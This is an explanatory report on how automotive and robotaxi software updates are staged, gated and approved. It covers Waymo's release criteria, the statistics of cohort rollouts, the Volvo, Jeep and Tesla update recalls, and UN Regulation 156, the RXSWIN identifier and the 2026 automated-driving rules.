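The owner of a robotaxi fleet can decide when each vehicle returns to the depot, which software version it runs and which roads it drives on. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). That month, after California's regulator barred its cars from the state's freeways because several had entered construction zones, Waymo took them off freeways across the United States. It was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's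 *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Either the company or an authority can therefore pause a fleet, and can limit the pause to one type of road while the rest of the service keeps running.

Robotaxis also accumulate driving hours faster. If each drives ten hours a day, 100 of them drive as many hours as 1,000 private cars driven one hour a day. But they cover fewer cities and far fewer hardware variants, and they have no driver to notice odd braking, which a passenger looking at a phone is less likely to notice.

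### Waymo's criteria for approving a release

Before a rollout begins, somebody has to decide that the software is good enough for the first cohort. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to make this decision. Waymo's public summary, *Safe to Deploy*, adds that the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle platforms.

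Several criteria concern how the software drives. Waymo tests it in conflicts that other road users start and compares the outcome with a reference, such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive human driver. It also predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares these rates with a human benchmark. It sets target rates for cars that stop improperly, get stranded or drive too slowly, checks compliance with traffic rules, and looks separately at encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. The reviewers also check how often they are still discovering new situations with a high potential for injury, because frequent discoveries mean that the list of known situations is probably far from complete.

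Most of the other criteria concern the company's preparation. Engineers must have analysed the hazards and assessed how an attacker could get in. For each requirement, the software must have passed an explicit test, or engineers must have judged the risk of leaving the requirement open. They rate each bug by its worst plausible outcome. Any risk above "very low" needs an owner's attention and a deadline. The last criterion, field safety, covers monitoring once the cars are in service and immediate action, up to suspending the service.

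Each method has an owner, who reports on the release and proposes targets. A steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. The targets are set before each evaluation starts, which makes it harder to change them once the results are known.

The Board can also exclude conditions in which confidence is lower, such as dense fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, divide the mileage between cities and set a plan for phased rollout. A mileage cap limits harm more directly than a cap on the number of cars, because harm depends on how far they drive. Waymo then checks whether the cars on the road perform as the reviewers predicted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described this check.

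Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. The Board weighs the twelve results by judgement rather than combining them into a score. No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked entire deployments in the past. An outsider can therefore see what Waymo looks at but can't check whether a given release should have passed. The people who independently review the process also work for Waymo.

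Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, also found it difficult to define when an automated driving system is safe enough, and none reported a generally effective solution. Carmakers whose systems only assist the driver could borrow from Waymo's criteria. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, 2026), the journal version of the criteria, suggests combining them with checks on how people interact with the system.

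### How likely a cohort is to reveal a defect

Suppose a defect strikes at random, on average r times per hour of driving, and the cohort drives T hours in total. Split the T hours into n very short pieces. The chance that nothing happens in one piece is about 1 − rT/n, so the chance that nothing happens in any of them is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT). The chance of at least one event is therefore

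P = 1 − exp(−rT).

The same formula gives an upper bound on r when the cohort has driven T hours without an event. The bound is the rate at which an event-free record of that length would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting exp(−rT) to 5% gives rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so r is below about 3/T with 95% confidence.

Take a defect that strikes once per 100,000 hours. Cars that drive an hour a day for a week give these results:

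| Cars | Hours driven | Chance of at least one event | Rates that a clean week rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 700 | 0.7% | Above 1 in 230 hours |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 7% | Above 1 in 2,300 hours |
| 10,000 | 70,000 | 50% | Above 1 in 23,000 hours |
| 50,000 | 350,000 | 97% | Above 1 in 117,000 hours |

A first cohort of 1,000 cars will probably not reveal this defect, though it occurs five times a day once all 500,000 cars have the update. In the example rollout, the three customer cohorts together drive 511,000 hours before the final release, and the chance that the defect occurs at least once in that time is 99%. But by then 61,000 cars are running the software, and the defect will have occurred about five times on average.

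Staging works much better against frequent faults. A defect that occurs once per 1,000 hours has a 99.9% chance of appearing in the first cohort. It would cause about seven events there in the week, compared with 3,500 if the whole fleet had received the update at once.

A staged rollout cannot measure the rates of the rarest outcomes, such as fatal crashes. *Certified Control* (2021) gives 275 million miles as the distance automated cars would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that their rate of fatal crashes is below that of human drivers. This matches the 3/T rule, since 3 divided by 275 million miles is 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. A cohort of 1,000 cars that each drive 25 miles a day would have to go 30 years without a single death to reach that distance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns more generally that demonstrating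 very low failure rates may require infeasible amounts of failure-free operation. Gates therefore have to rely on events that are more common than injuries, such as needless braking, and on the assumption that these events are correlated with injuries.

Each new version also has to build up its operating record from zero. Some of the earlier record may count if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse than the old one, but the rollout is meant to test whether that is true.

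These figures hold only if somebody recognises each event at once. Suppose reports take three days to reach the right engineer, and only one event in five is recognised as a software fault. Drivers may blame themselves or a shadow on the road, and the workshop finds no fault code. By the end of a one-week window, the engineer has reports from only the first four days. For 10,000 cars, that covers 40,000 hours of driving, equivalent to 8,000 hours with every event recognised. The chance of catching the defect falls from 50% to 8%, and a week without reports rules out only rates above one in 2,700 hours. Halving the delay or training workshops to recognise the fault may therefore help as much as adding thousands of cars.

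Developers can base the pace of cohort growth on the software's driving record so far. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one such method, confidence bootstrapping, in which developers calculate a cautious lower limit on the chance that the next stretch of driving will pass without a failure, and expand only as far as that limit allows. The permitted stretch gets longer as failure-free hours accumulate.

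Someone who initially treats every value of r as equally likely should conclude, after T clean hours, that the next t hours will be clean with probability T/(T + t). That probability is 1 in 2 for another T hours and 1 in 11 for a cohort that drives ten times as much. Manufacturers expand by a factor of ten anyway, and they can justify it only with evidence from before the release, such as simulation, or by arguing that the failures in question would be mild.

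### When waiting does more harm than a faulty fix

Critics of staging can point out that many updates are meant to fix dangerous software. For each week that the cyclist fix is limited to a cohort of 1,000 cars, the other 499,000 continue to brake too late. Bhattacharjee and Shi argue that saving up changes for one big release also delays safety fixes, and makes it harder to find out which change caused a new problem.

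The answer depends on five quantities:

- a, the injuries per day that the old defect causes across the fleet;
- D, the average number of days by which staging delays the fix;
- p, the probability that the fix contains a dangerous fault of its own;
- b and t, the injuries per day that such a fault would cause if every car had it, and the number of days until the company notices and stops it.

Waiting leads to about a × D injuries, and releasing to everybody at once leads to about p × b × t. The fast release is right when the first number is larger.

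In the example rollout, the average car waits 20 days for the update. If the old defect injures somebody once per 5 million hours, the fleet has one injury every ten days, so the delay results in 2 injuries. Suppose the new version has a 2% chance of a fault that would injure one person a day and take ten days to stop. Releasing it to everyone at once would cause an expected 0.02 × 1 × 10 = 0.2 injuries, a tenth as many. The manufacturer should therefore send the fix to every car as soon as it has passed its tests. Staging could reduce injuries only if the chance of such a fault exceeded 20%.

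If the old defect were 20 times rarer, causing one injury per 100 million hours, waiting would lead to an expected 0.1 injuries. The risk from a faulty fix would still be 0.2, so staging would be the better choice. The choice is even clearer for most updates that add a feature or improve comfort, because a is zero for them.

The hardest number to estimate is p. Of the 232 American software recalls that AutoSoftToday counted for 2025, 31 (13%) needed rework. That is much higher than 2%, though a remedy that needs rework may have failed to fix the old defect, without adding a new danger. Even at 13%, the urgent fix in the example should go out at once (1.3 injuries against 2).

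The comparison also overstates the benefit of staging, because it assumes that the early cohorts would prevent all the harm from a faulty fix. A fault that injures one person per 500,000 hours has a 36% chance of injuring nobody during the 511,000 hours of the customer stages. If that happens and no near misses reveal the fault, it will reach the whole fleet after a three-week delay.

The case for a fast release is also weaker because the fix may not work. NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy. If a fix has a 50% chance of working, delaying it causes half as much expected harm as delaying one that is certain to work. The gate also needs a signal that shows whether the old problem has gone away.

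Companies have options between three weeks of staging and none. They can shorten each window to a day and accept detecting only frequent faults. This is often worthwhile, because frequent faults would do the most damage in a fast release. They can also send the fix first to the cars that need it most, in this case those in cities with many cyclists. Keeping an urgent fix small and leaving new features for later should lower p. Sanghi would also reserve the strictest gates for changes that affect driving behaviour, fault handling or timing, and give low-risk updates a shorter first stage.

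Sometimes the company can remove the urgency by suspending the affected function. While Waymo's cars stay off the freeways, the defect with closed freeway lanes can't hurt anyone, so the company can take the time to test the remedy properly. A carmaker can likewise switch off lane keeping or automatic parking, but it can't switch off the brakes.

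## Three faulty updates and how long they took to catch

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, normally with a chronology of how it found the defect. Volvo, Tesla and Jeep's owner Stellantis have each reported an update that made cars more dangerous. The companies' own dates show how quickly each fault came to light and how long the correction took. None of the three described any gates, and only Tesla mentioned releasing the software to a limited group, so one can only estimate what a more careful rollout would have caught.

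### Volvo, 2025: no brakes after a long descent

Version 3.5.14 of Volvo's software changed the brake control unit, among other things. The fault appeared in a setting that makes the electric motor slow the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator. Volvo calls this setting B mode in plug-in hybrids and One Pedal Drive in electric cars. If a car coasted downhill in this setting for about 100 seconds and the driver then pressed the brake pedal, the pedal might produce no brake pressure. The driver got no warning beforehand.

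Volvo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) on 12 June and a fuller version on 24 June. With the notices to dealers and owners, they give this timeline:

- 25 April 2025: Volvo releases version 3.5.14. (The public release notes, Volvo's *Software Updates*, give 22 April.)
- 13 May: Volvo receives the first report of the symptom.
- 11 June: Engineers reproduce the fault, and Volvo decides to inform the authorities.
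- 12 June: Volvo begins warning owners not to use the two modes. It has no correction yet. In Volvo's *Recall R10329* (2025), the company orders dealers to stop delivering affected cars.
- 16 June: Volvo launches the recall and gives workshops a corrected version, 3.6.4. According to Volvo Car USA, cars will start to receive it over the air later that week.
- 15 July: About 1,000 of the 11,469 recalled American cars still lack the correction, and NHTSA issues an urgent warning to their owners.
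- 30 April 2026: The number of corrected cars stands at 11,387, or 99.3%, in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026).

Volvo told NHTSA of three accidents, none with injuries. One is probably the crash in Carscoops' *My Volvo Lost Brakes And Crashed After Software Update*, which happened in California on 13 May, the day of the first report. A dealer had installed version 3.5.14 in the two-month-old car a few hours earlier. About 100 seconds into a descent on a narrow mountain road, the car began to speed up, and the driver steered into the hillside to avoid going over a cliff. The car's recorder shows that the speed rose during the last five seconds before impact, even though the driver was pressing the brake and not touching the accelerator. Volvo reviewed the data and agreed that they matched the defect.

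The first report came 18 days after release. Volvo took another 29 days to reproduce the fault and 5 more to fix it, for a total of 52 days. It reported no halt during the 29-day investigation, and the recall includes cars built as late as 11 June. Volvo also released two newer versions on 2 June, but it accepts only 3.6.4 or later as the remedy.

Volvo issued the update to fix the reversing camera, not the brakes. Owners had been reporting since April 2021 that the camera's picture sometimes failed to appear. After a meeting with NHTSA in March 2025, Volvo recalled 413,151 American cars, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-282* (2025) records. The remedy was version 3.5.14, which Volvo's *Recall R10320 WAM Upgrade* (2025) lists as a "Total Upgrade". The new version also changed lane keeping, speed-limit prediction, tyre-pressure monitoring and the feel of the brake pedal, so a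 camera repair could change a car's brake software.

NHTSA was pressing Volvo to fix the camera, but Volvo knew of no crash or injury from the defect in four years, so a few more weeks of staging would have added very little safety risk. Complaints about the camera led Volvo to open a new investigation in July, and it filed the replacement recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2025), on 23 December. Volvo lists the new corrective software as version 5.0.5.

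The faulty version, 3.5.14, seems more likely to have reached the cars through workshops than over the air, though this isn't certain. Volvo's release notes list it as available only in workshops, and *Volvo Recalls 14,000 EVs And PHEVs Because Their Brakes Might Fail* (Dnistran, 2025) reports the same. The notes are imperfect evidence because they also list 3.6.4 as workshop-only, while Volvo's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall* (2025), offers that version over the air. Still, the California driver got 3.5.14 from a dealer. NHTSA's July warning describes the camera remedy as an over-the-air update, possibly because Volvo planned to send a later version with camera changes that way.

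If it is right, technicians handled these cars and did not notice anything wrong. This is unsurprising, because few technicians would coast for 100 seconds on a test drive, and none could in a flat town. At 50 km/h, coasting for that long takes 1.4 kilometres of road, and on a 5% slope the car descends about 70 metres.

A smaller first cohort would probably have missed the fault too. If each of the 11,469 cars drove an hour a day and had the software for, on average, half of the 48 days before the warning, they drove about 275,000 hours in total, with three accidents, or one per 92,000 hours. At that rate, a cohort of 1,000 susceptible cars would have had a 7% chance of an accident in a week.

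Most Volvos weren't susceptible, either. The brake recall covered plug-in hybrids and electric cars of model years 2025 and 2026, plus older ones whose brake control unit had been replaced, which suggests the fault depended on a newer variant of the unit. The brake recall was about 3% the size of the camera recall, so a random 1,000 cars from the camera recall might have included 28 susceptible ones, with a 0.2% chance of an accident in a week. This figure is rough because the recalls cover different model years and Volvo counted only cars that already had the faulty software. Drivers may also have lost their brakes briefly without crashing or complaining, in which case the fault was easier to find than the accidents suggest.

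A gate that reacts to a single severe event would have done better. A car that speeds up for five seconds with the brake pedal pressed is hardly ever behaving normally, and at least one car recorded exactly that. If Volvo had paused installations on the first credible report, it could have stopped the spread on 13 May instead of 12 June. Better still, a scripted descent of a few minutes in each driving mode would probably have exposed the fault before release. (A supervisory core could not have helped, because it needs working brakes.)

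### Jeep, 2025: loss of drive on a Friday evening

Stellantis received its first complaint within hours of releasing an update for plug-in hybrid Jeep Wranglers. The update was meant to patch the telematics unit, which connects the car to the mobile network. With the new software, communication between this unit and the hybrid controller was sometimes incomplete. The controller could then restart while the car was moving, which cut drive power without warning.

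The dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) and from Bell (2025), in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*:

- Friday 10 October 2025: Stellantis releases the update, which owners install by accepting a pop-up message. The first complaints reach the company the same day.
- Saturday 11 October: In the evening, Stellantis starts sending an automatic rollback. It also cancels the update once its engineers know of the problem.
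- Tuesday 14 October: NHTSA phones the company about more than 200 complaints, and the company's safety office opens an investigation.
- Thursday 16 October: Stellantis decides that the cars have a safety defect. It files the recall of 24,238 vehicles the next day.
- February 2026: The recall is still without a final remedy, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026).

Stellantis did not say when it reproduced the fault. It told NHTSA that it had prevented further power losses through "an update to the backend policy", a change on its servers. This may be the rollback that Bell describes, with the servers instructing each car to reinstall the old version. The rollback corrected the fault, and Hurd (2025), in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes*, notes that owners lost nothing important because the patch had not fixed anything critical.

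The rollback didn't reach everybody quickly, because the car had to be switched on for at least ten minutes in a place with good reception. Some owners had already had their cars towed to dealers, and a few of those dealers didn't know that an update was to blame. The Drive (2025) reported that the faulty package left the displayed version number unchanged, so owners couldn't tell from the screen which version they had. Releasing the update on a Friday made all this worse, since the complaints came in over the weekend.

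A smaller first cohort would almost certainly have revealed this fault. More than 200 complaints from 24,238 cars is over 8 per 1,000, so a cohort of 1,000 would have produced about eight within four days. A cohort of 100 would more likely than not have produced at least one. These figures include only complaints to the American regulator. By 14 October, the company also had 111 customer-assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records, some possibly about the same cars. It knew of no accidents or injuries.

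A gate on control-unit restarts could have caught the fault sooner than complaints did, if the cars reported the restarts. But Stellantis might not have applied a strict gate to this update. The patch was for a communications box, and a company that sorts updates by the function they are meant to change would have classed it as low-risk.

Stellantis told NHTSA that the release left out some similar plug-in Wranglers. The 24,238 cars in the release may therefore have been one stage of a larger rollout, or all the cars that needed the patch. If they were one stage, it was far larger than necessary to catch a fault this common.

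Workshops might have found the fault as well. If 1% of the cars had lost power on a technician's first drive, workshops would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one case after updating 300 cars. But somebody would still have had to connect the power loss with the update.

### Tesla, 2021: braking for no reason

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 2021.36.5.2 to customers with early access to Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system it was still testing. By the next morning, some were reporting that their cars gave false collision warnings and braked for dangers that didn't exist.

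The cause was faulty communication between two chips. A parked Tesla can put one of them to sleep while the car monitors its surroundings (Sentry Mode) or waits to move without a driver (Summon Standby). When the car woke up, the new software sometimes failed to restore communication properly, and the neural networks that process the camera images ran less regularly. They could then assign another vehicle a negative speed, presumably as if it were coming towards the car, and the emergency braking system reacted.

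NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives Tesla's account of what followed. Within hours of the first reports on Sunday, the company cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off collision warning and emergency braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both. By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a fix, which they tested overnight. Tesla began releasing it on Monday 25 October and declared a recall on Tuesday. By 12 November, all 11,728 cars had the fixed version or a later one. Tesla had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes or injuries.

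Switching off emergency braking stopped the false braking but left each car without the feature's protection until it installed the correction. The correction was tested for one night before Tesla sent it to the whole group. It worked, but, as in the Volvo case, a fix can introduce a worse defect than the one it corrects.

The early-access group was effectively a cohort, and it kept the fault from reaching other Tesla owners. It was also larger than necessary to detect this fault. The 39 reports work out to 3.3 per 1,000 cars in two days, so a cohort of 1,000 would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one report in that time. Ordinary owners, however, might report less often than people who have signed up to try unfinished software. Tesla did not tell NHTSA whether it had also divided the early-access group into stages, or how many cars had not yet installed the update when it cancelled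 the release.

A rollout gate that compared emergency braking in updated and non-updated cars could have caught the fault on the first morning. A workshop check would probably have missed it, because the chip doesn't enter sleep mode when a technician programs a car and drives it straight away.

### Why Volvo took so much longer

| | Volvo, 2025 | Jeep, 2025 | Tesla, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cars exposed | 11,469 | 24,238 | 11,728 |
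| Release to first report | 18 days | Same day | Next morning |
| First report to reproduction | 29 days | No date given | Same day |
| Release to correction | 52 days | 1 day for the rollback; no final remedy after almost 4 months | 2 days |
| Completion | 99.3% in the April 2026 report | No final remedy to install by February 2026 | 100% within 20 days |
| Trigger | About 100 seconds of downhill coasting in one mode | Ordinary driving | Driving near other vehicles after the car wakes from standby |

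Volvo's fault took longer to catch mainly because its trigger was rarer. Thousands of Jeep and Tesla owners met the conditions for failure on the first day, while a Volvo owner in a flat region might never have met them. Installing the software at workshops probably added to the delay, because cars received it only as their owners came in, but it also limited the harm. By the first progress report on the camera recall, in July, dealers and later updates had remedied 135,417 of the 413,151 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V282* (2026). An over-the-air release in April could have put the faulty brake software into many more susceptible cars before anyone knew of the danger.

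The companies also differed in how they could respond once they knew about the fault. Tesla could disable the affected functions remotely, and Stellantis could restore the earlier software version without asking owners. Volvo asked drivers to avoid a setting, then had to wait for them to accept an update or visit a dealer. Its letter to owners is dated 15 July, a month after the fix was ready, although it had sent warnings through its app much earlier.

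In all three chronologies, the first sign of trouble was a customer report. None of the companies mentioned an alarm from its own fleet monitoring. They may have left such alarms out, but if there were none, how quickly a fault was detected depended on drivers noticing it, blaming the car and telling somebody. That worked within a day for sudden braking and loss of power. It would work much less well for an update that made a car slightly slower to recognise cyclists, and such a fault may never appear in a recall report.

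### How many recalls updates cause

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the recalls caused by software updates. NHTSA's annual report instead counts the vehicles in recalls that manufacturers remedied at least partly over the air, which came to 4,404,887 in 2025. Volvo accounts for 837,771 of these, exactly the number of vehicles in its camera, brake and replacement camera recalls combined. Nearly a fifth of the year's total therefore comes from a single chain of recalls, in which NHTSA counted many of the same cars two or three times.

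AutoSoftToday comes closest to a count, attributing 18% of the 31 repeat software recalls of 2025, or five or six, to failed over-the-air updates. In one example, an update to the anti-lock brakes of Ford's electric Mach-E interfered with its power braking. The category includes both updates that created a new defect and updates that did not install. It leaves out cases like Jeep's, where the faulty update was not a remedy for an earlier recall, and perhaps Volvo's, if the faulty software came from workshops.

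Sources disagree even on the total number of software recalls. AutoSoftToday's *Software Recall Statistics* lists 232 in 2025, affecting nearly 18 million vehicles. Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026) reports a count of 119 by the company Recall Masters, affecting 8.19 million. Different definitions of a software recall could explain the gap, but it makes any percentage of recalls caused by updates doubtful.

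It is also unclear whether any recall from 2026 belongs with these three cases. The nearest candidate is a recall of about 83,000 Ram pickups for a defect in their anti-lock brake software. Gunn (2026), in *83,000 Ram pickup trucks recalled for after problems with brake software*, reported the recall on 24 November but did not attribute the defect to an update, so the trucks may have left the factory with it.

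## Who must approve an update

No American authority had to approve the Volvo, Jeep or Tesla update before customers received it. In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority sometimes has to approve an update first. These countries use type approval, in which an authority certifies, before a model goes on sale, that it meets separate regulations for braking, steering, emergency braking and so on. An update can change a car so much that the certificate no longer describes it. UN Regulation 156 therefore requires the manufacturer to check whether each update affects anything the authority approved.

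### The manufacturer's decision

In the text that Glama reproduces, the manufacturer needs a process for checking whether an update:

- changes a parameter that defines an approved system or that formed part of its approval;
- adds, alters or switches on a function that was absent or inactive when the authority approved the car;
- makes entries in the approval documents out of date, or means that the old test results no longer cover the car;
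- affects any other system that the car needs for safe operation.

If an update does not affect an approval, the manufacturer records its reasoning and can release the update without an authority seeing it first. This applies even to updates of safety-relevant systems outside the approvals, for which the regulation requires only an assessment and a record.

If the update does affect an approval, the manufacturer goes back to the authority that granted it. Regulation 156 sets out the procedure for changes to approvals granted under it, and other UN regulations have similar clauses. The authority can accept that the changed vehicle still complies, or require a new report from a technical service, the organisation that carries out its tests. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval and informs the other countries that apply the regulation. These clauses set no deadline for the authority's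 decision.

The update that makes a car brake earlier for cyclists would probably need this second route, because it changes when the car brakes, and automatic emergency braking in cars has its own approval under UN Regulation 152. The company that wants to release an update also decides whether an authority must look at it, and that decision is harder for a retrained camera network with the same specification. If the network still passes every approval test, the manufacturer can reasonably conclude that the old results cover it, though it may have become worse at detecting cyclists at dusk.

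### An audit of the company

Authorities audit how a company makes these decisions. The organisation and procedures it uses to manage updates are called its software update management system. *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026), from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that manufacturers submit this system for assessment and that the agency's auditors interview the people involved. In the EU, the regulation has covered all new vehicle types since July 2024. Since July 2026 it has also covered new cars of older types if their manufacturer sends out updates that affect approved characteristics.

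A manufacturer whose system passes the check receives a certificate valid for at most three years. The authority can check the system again at any time and withdraw the certificate, and the manufacturer must report changes that affect it. If the certificate expires rather than being withdrawn, existing vehicle approvals remain valid.

The manufacturer must also keep a file on each update that records its purpose, the systems it may affect, which of these are type-approved and whether the company sought an approval. The file also lists the target vehicles and confirms that the software passed its tests. An auditor who disagrees with a decision not to seek approval can therefore see how the company reached it, though perhaps long after the update went out.

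Authorities don't automatically accept one another's certificates, and according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, several governments have opposed automatic recognition. In September 2026, industry groups objected to a proposal that the same authority should issue both the management certificate and the vehicle approval, because a company that gets approvals in several countries could then need two or three certificates for one system.

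### RXSWIN, the software identification number

An inspector needs to be able to connect the files at the manufacturer's headquarters with the software in a particular car. The regulation provides an identifier for this, the RXSWIN (RX Software Identification Number). The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so a car has one identifier for its steering software under Regulation 79 and another for its emergency braking software under Regulation 152. Each identifier covers all the software relevant to approval under its regulation, even if that software runs on several control units.

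Each RXSWIN has a register that lists the software versions and their hashes before and after every update. If an update leads to an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must change the RXSWIN. It must also protect the RXSWIN in the car against unauthorised changes.

If the authority extends the emergency braking approval for the cyclist update, a car that still reports the old number has either missed the update or received it without the new number. An undeclared change doesn't alter the number, so finding one requires reading the actual software versions or hashes and comparing them with the register.

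### The 01 series and ISO 24089

The original regulation let manufacturers decide whether to use RXSWINs. Its first major revision, the 01 series of amendments, updates these provisions. Countries adopted the revision by 42 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). None objected in the following six months, so it became binding on 4 June 2026 for all countries that apply the regulation (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026). In the EU, publication in the Official Journal completes the process (European Commission, 2025).

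According to a paper on interpreting the new series, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer that updates registered cars must assign an RXSWIN to every approval it assesses for the update, except for systems it does not plan to update. The paper also proposes dropping the duty to declare each new software version separately, because manufacturers now declare versions under each regulation anyway. Some details of the new duties were therefore still under discussion.

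GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add rules on software identification and updates directly to the regulations for braking, steering and driver assistance. If the rules or the hardware change during a model's production, a manufacturer could apply for separate approvals for the software in cars already on the road and in new ones. Without separate approvals, it would be awkward to correct the brake software in a three-year-old car when the current model has a different brake unit.

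ISO 24089, published in 2023, is the international standard for software update engineering. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls it the closest standard to Regulation 156. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's guidance on the regulation cites ISO 24089 to help manufacturers show how they meet the requirements.

Neither Regulation 156 nor ISO 24089 prescribes a staged rollout. The regulation requires a list of target vehicles and a check that the update is compatible with them, but a manufacturer can then send the update to all 500,000 vehicles on the same evening. ISO 24089 is voluntary, so it can't impose cohorts or gates. Approval is therefore separate from staging, and even an unapproved update may go through a month of careful stages.

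### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first general rules for automated driving systems. It voted on them twice because two groups of countries work under different treaties (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Parties to a 1958 agreement, including the EU and Japan, recognise one another's approvals, and for them the rules are UN Regulation 185. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, and for them the rules are Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

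As of early December 2026, neither Regulation 185 nor the GTR binds a manufacturer by itself. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but the legal notice for Regulation 185 gives a later date. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July, and it becomes law six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The GTR is a template for national rules. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't.

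The rules cover systems at Level 3 and above. Driver assistance stays under other regulations, including UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which has its own sections on monitoring and software identification.

The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument that uses claims, reasoning and evidence to establish that the system is safe enough for the road. One claim might be that the car yields to cyclists at junctions, supported by simulations, track tests and road tests. The system must meet the standard of a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the approval authority reviews the safety case in type-approval countries, while an assessor may do so elsewhere. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, not only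 its updates.

Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer must monitor how they perform and report important safety events. Researchers are still working out which measurements predict crashes. A study presented by the European Commission in October 2026, and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Measurements like these could also serve as gates in a staged rollout. They could still make poor alarms despite their high scores, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing that even a small false-positive rate would produce more false alarms than real ones.

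It is less settled how much the software may change before the safety case needs a new review. The drafting group put "system updates and thresholds" on its list for a second phase of work, alongside driving systems that consist of a single large AI model. That phase starts with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its proposals are due by January 2029. The list doesn't define the thresholds, but they presumably concern how big a change must be to require a new review. In a single large model, a small amount of retraining can alter behaviour in situations the developers didn't mean to affect, so the size of a change in the code is a poor guide to its effect on the road.

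The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies train, test and change their AI models, partly so that each update would not need a new approval. This would extend the approach of Regulation 156 to neural networks and leave the company to judge whether a new model is safe.

### The United States: release first, recall later

American law does not require carmakers to get approval for an update. NHTSA sets safety standards, which must be objective and measurable, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. A carmaker can change its emergency braking without asking NHTSA, but it remains responsible for compliance and must recall the cars if the change creates a safety defect. A recall depends on someone finding the defect, which took weeks in Volvo's case.

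As of May 2026, there was no federal safety standard for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed chapters on safety cases and on monitoring after deployment. It is taking comments until July 2027.

The United States nevertheless voted for the GTR, and its carmakers supported it with reservations. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), told NHTSA that reviewing safety cases before deployment is in effect type approval, which the agency has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff to carry out. It suggested that NHTSA could instead audit the documents and concentrate on monitoring and enforcement after release.

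### China: file first

Chinese carmakers must file an over-the-air update with the authorities before releasing it. The industry ministry, which approves vehicle models, and the market regulator, which supervises recalls, set this requirement in a joint notice of February 2025. A manufacturer that corrects a safety defect over the air must also treat the correction as a recall and make a separate filing for it. The rule is stricter for automated driving functions, which the ministry's 2021 guidelines forbid manufacturers to add or update over the air without approval.

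A mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, governs testing and has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It covers most of the same topics as Regulation 156, including how the car must behave when an installation fails.

The ministry is drafting mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that build on the GTR and go into more technical detail, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

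### Is prior approval worth the delay?

Supporters of prior approval can argue that it helps catch changes that companies miss or leave out. Volvo's camera repair, for example, also changed the brake unit's software. A manufacturer that has to list every approved system an update affects is more likely to notice such a side effect, and an authority that sees the list can ask for a brake test. The register of versions and hashes also makes it riskier to leave a change undeclared. Outside reviewers also don't have a launch date to meet.

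It is less clear that a reviewer would find the fault itself. An ordinary brake test would probably not include the long descent that exposed Volvo's fault, so Volvo's update could have passed. Approval tests cover known situations, so they can miss the worst update faults, which have tended to appear in situations that nobody thought to test.

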